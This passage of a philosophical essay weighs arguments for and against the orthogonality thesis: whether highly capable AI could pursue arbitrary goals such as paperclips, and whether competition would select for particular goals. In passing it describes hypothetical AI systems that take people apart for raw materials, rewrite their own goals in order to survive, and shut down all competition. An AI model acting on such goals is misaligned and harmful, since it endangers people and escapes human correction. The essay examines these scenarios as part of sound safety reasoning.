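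Some participants may have assumed that OmegaAI's developers would make it behave well. The researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people made the same inference about Tom and the breakthrough in the story affected only intelligence. They accept that more capable AI models currently tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and worry that people who credit intelligence instead will see less need for it.

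These findings affect who should argue first. *Burdens of Proof* notes that anyone who challenges a widely held view usually has to give reasons. A defender of orthogonality who addresses the British public should therefore begin with an argument, while on a forum where nearly everyone accepts the thesis, the critic should begin. Whether the thesis is true doesn't depend on the audience. People's expectations about Tom may also reflect long experience of other people, but that experience is a weak guide to machines that acquire their motives in different ways.

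### The defender's argument without "intelligence"

The word "intelligence" can make either side's view sound better than it is. Armstrong prefers "efficiency", and contrasts the plausible-sounding claim that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality with the ridiculous-sounding claim that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task. He also repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. But "algorithm" is loaded too, because it suggests a narrow program, while critics mean something that understands the whole world.

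A fairer term is "capacity to bring about outcomes". It covers a system that can predict, plan, persuade and build in almost any setting, and doesn't imply that the system is wise. The defender can then argue as follows:

1. Which actions would lead to the most paperclips is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether paperclips are worth having.
2. A system could be extremely good at answering such questions, including questions about what people will think and do.
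3. A system could act on these answers alone, without acting on any judgement about what is worth doing.
4. Acting in this way wouldn't make it much worse at finding the answers.
5. So a system could have an enormous capacity to bring about outcomes and use it only to make paperclips.

Much of this comes from Yudkowsky, who describes a paperclip maximiser as built "entirely out of is-questions", meaning questions of fact. The value of human life plays no part in its decision to take someone apart for raw materials, so it isn't disagreeing with us about that value. When it rewrites its own code, it chooses the new code only by how many paperclips that code would lead to. We could watch it for ever without learning anything about what is right or justified.

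A rationalist can accept every line of the argument. Korsgaard can still say that the system doesn't really act, Gewirth that it contradicts itself, and Parfit that its preference is open to rational criticism. The argument doesn't beg the question against them, because its premises are about what a machine could do, while their rationalism is about what reason requires.

A rationalist who wants to resist the conclusion needs a reason to think the machine would be less capable, and can't just refuse to call it intelligent. Perhaps predicting people well requires a kind of moral understanding that also motivates action, in which case line 2 or line 3 is false. Line 4 is the least secure. Game-playing programs and idealised agents support it, but the programs are narrow and the idealised agents need far too much computing power. Still, line 4 is a claim about engineering, so people can test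 it without first agreeing about morality.

The defender gives up quite a lot by relying on this argument. It can't show that the machine is as rational as anyone else, or that morality is subjective. A "goal" is now just an outcome that the system steers towards, so the argument leaves open whether the system wants anything. It also doesn't establish how such a system might come to exist, how likely this is, or whether the system would keep its goal as it became more capable. Müller and Cannon could probably accept the argument, since they already grant that purely instrumental AI could do great damage.

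### The opponent's argument without moral truth

Opponents can make a similar repair. The Humean theory of motivation allows desires to change without any new belief, as hunger does after a meal, so an opponent can use premises that a Humean accepts:

1. Agents become highly capable through some process, such as training, redesigning themselves or competing with rivals.
2. Such processes can change an agent's final goals without giving it any moral insight.
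3. They change or eliminate some goals more often than others.
4. So agents that become highly capable in these ways will tend to have some final goals rather than others.

Line 2 is easy to support. De Blanc's robot had to reinterpret its goal when its map of the corridor changed, and Miller and colleagues' paperclip maximiser rewrote its own goal to survive. Railton's hypothesis about learning and concern for others would, if true, support line 3.

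*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, bases line 3 on competition. The essay grants that brilliant paperclip maximisers are possible and that no argument would persuade every mind. But it predicts that agents with narrow goals will lose to agents that value intelligence and the ability to keep their options open as ends in themselves. "Paperclip" is a concept on a human scale. A machine whose physics no longer used such concepts would have to keep translating between its picture of the world and paperclips, which the essay treats as a continuing disadvantage.

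Even a small disadvantage could matter. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agents that love intelligence and agents that love paperclips start with equal resources, but the first group's grow by 10 per cent a year and the second's by 9 per cent. After 500 years, the first group has about 96 times as much. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky proposed to count orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent. A machine with that handicap would confirm his thesis, but its rivals might still drive it out.

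It is less clear that keeping a fixed goal would put a machine at a disadvantage. A machine whose goal was to maximise the eventual number of paperclips would put off making them and invest in growth, as its rivals do, and keeping that goal in the meantime might take almost no resources. One reader of the essay also doubted that competition always favours intelligence, since ants are very successful and swarms of simple agents that copy themselves quickly might beat clever ones. The essay concedes that a machine with a narrow goal might win early and shut down all further competition. It also lists findings that would count against its view, such as capable models that keep their literal training targets when their picture of the world changes.

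An opponent who doesn't want to rely on competition can use Müller and Cannon's observation that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. A Humean can explain this as a contest between desires, without appealing to moral truths. If training gave a machine several final goals, reflection might change the balance between them in the same way. But this wouldn't affect a machine that wanted only paperclips, because it would have no other desire to weigh against that one.

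The opponent gives up the claim that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible, since a tendency allows exceptions. The argument therefore fails Dung's test, because it doesn't identify an ability that requires a particular final goal. The opponent also gives up the hope that intelligence leads to goodness, since according to the essay the winners might not care at all whether humans survive. A Humean could agree that the winners would all end up with much the same goal and still think that goal no better than making paperclips.

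One person could accept both arguments, because a system devoted to paperclips could exist even if highly capable agents will rarely be like that. Both arguments depend on how much capability an agent would lose by having a strange final goal. If the loss is crippling, the defender's fourth premise is false. If there is no loss, competition gives us no reason to expect strange goals to die out, though other processes might still change them. A small loss is compatible with both conclusions.
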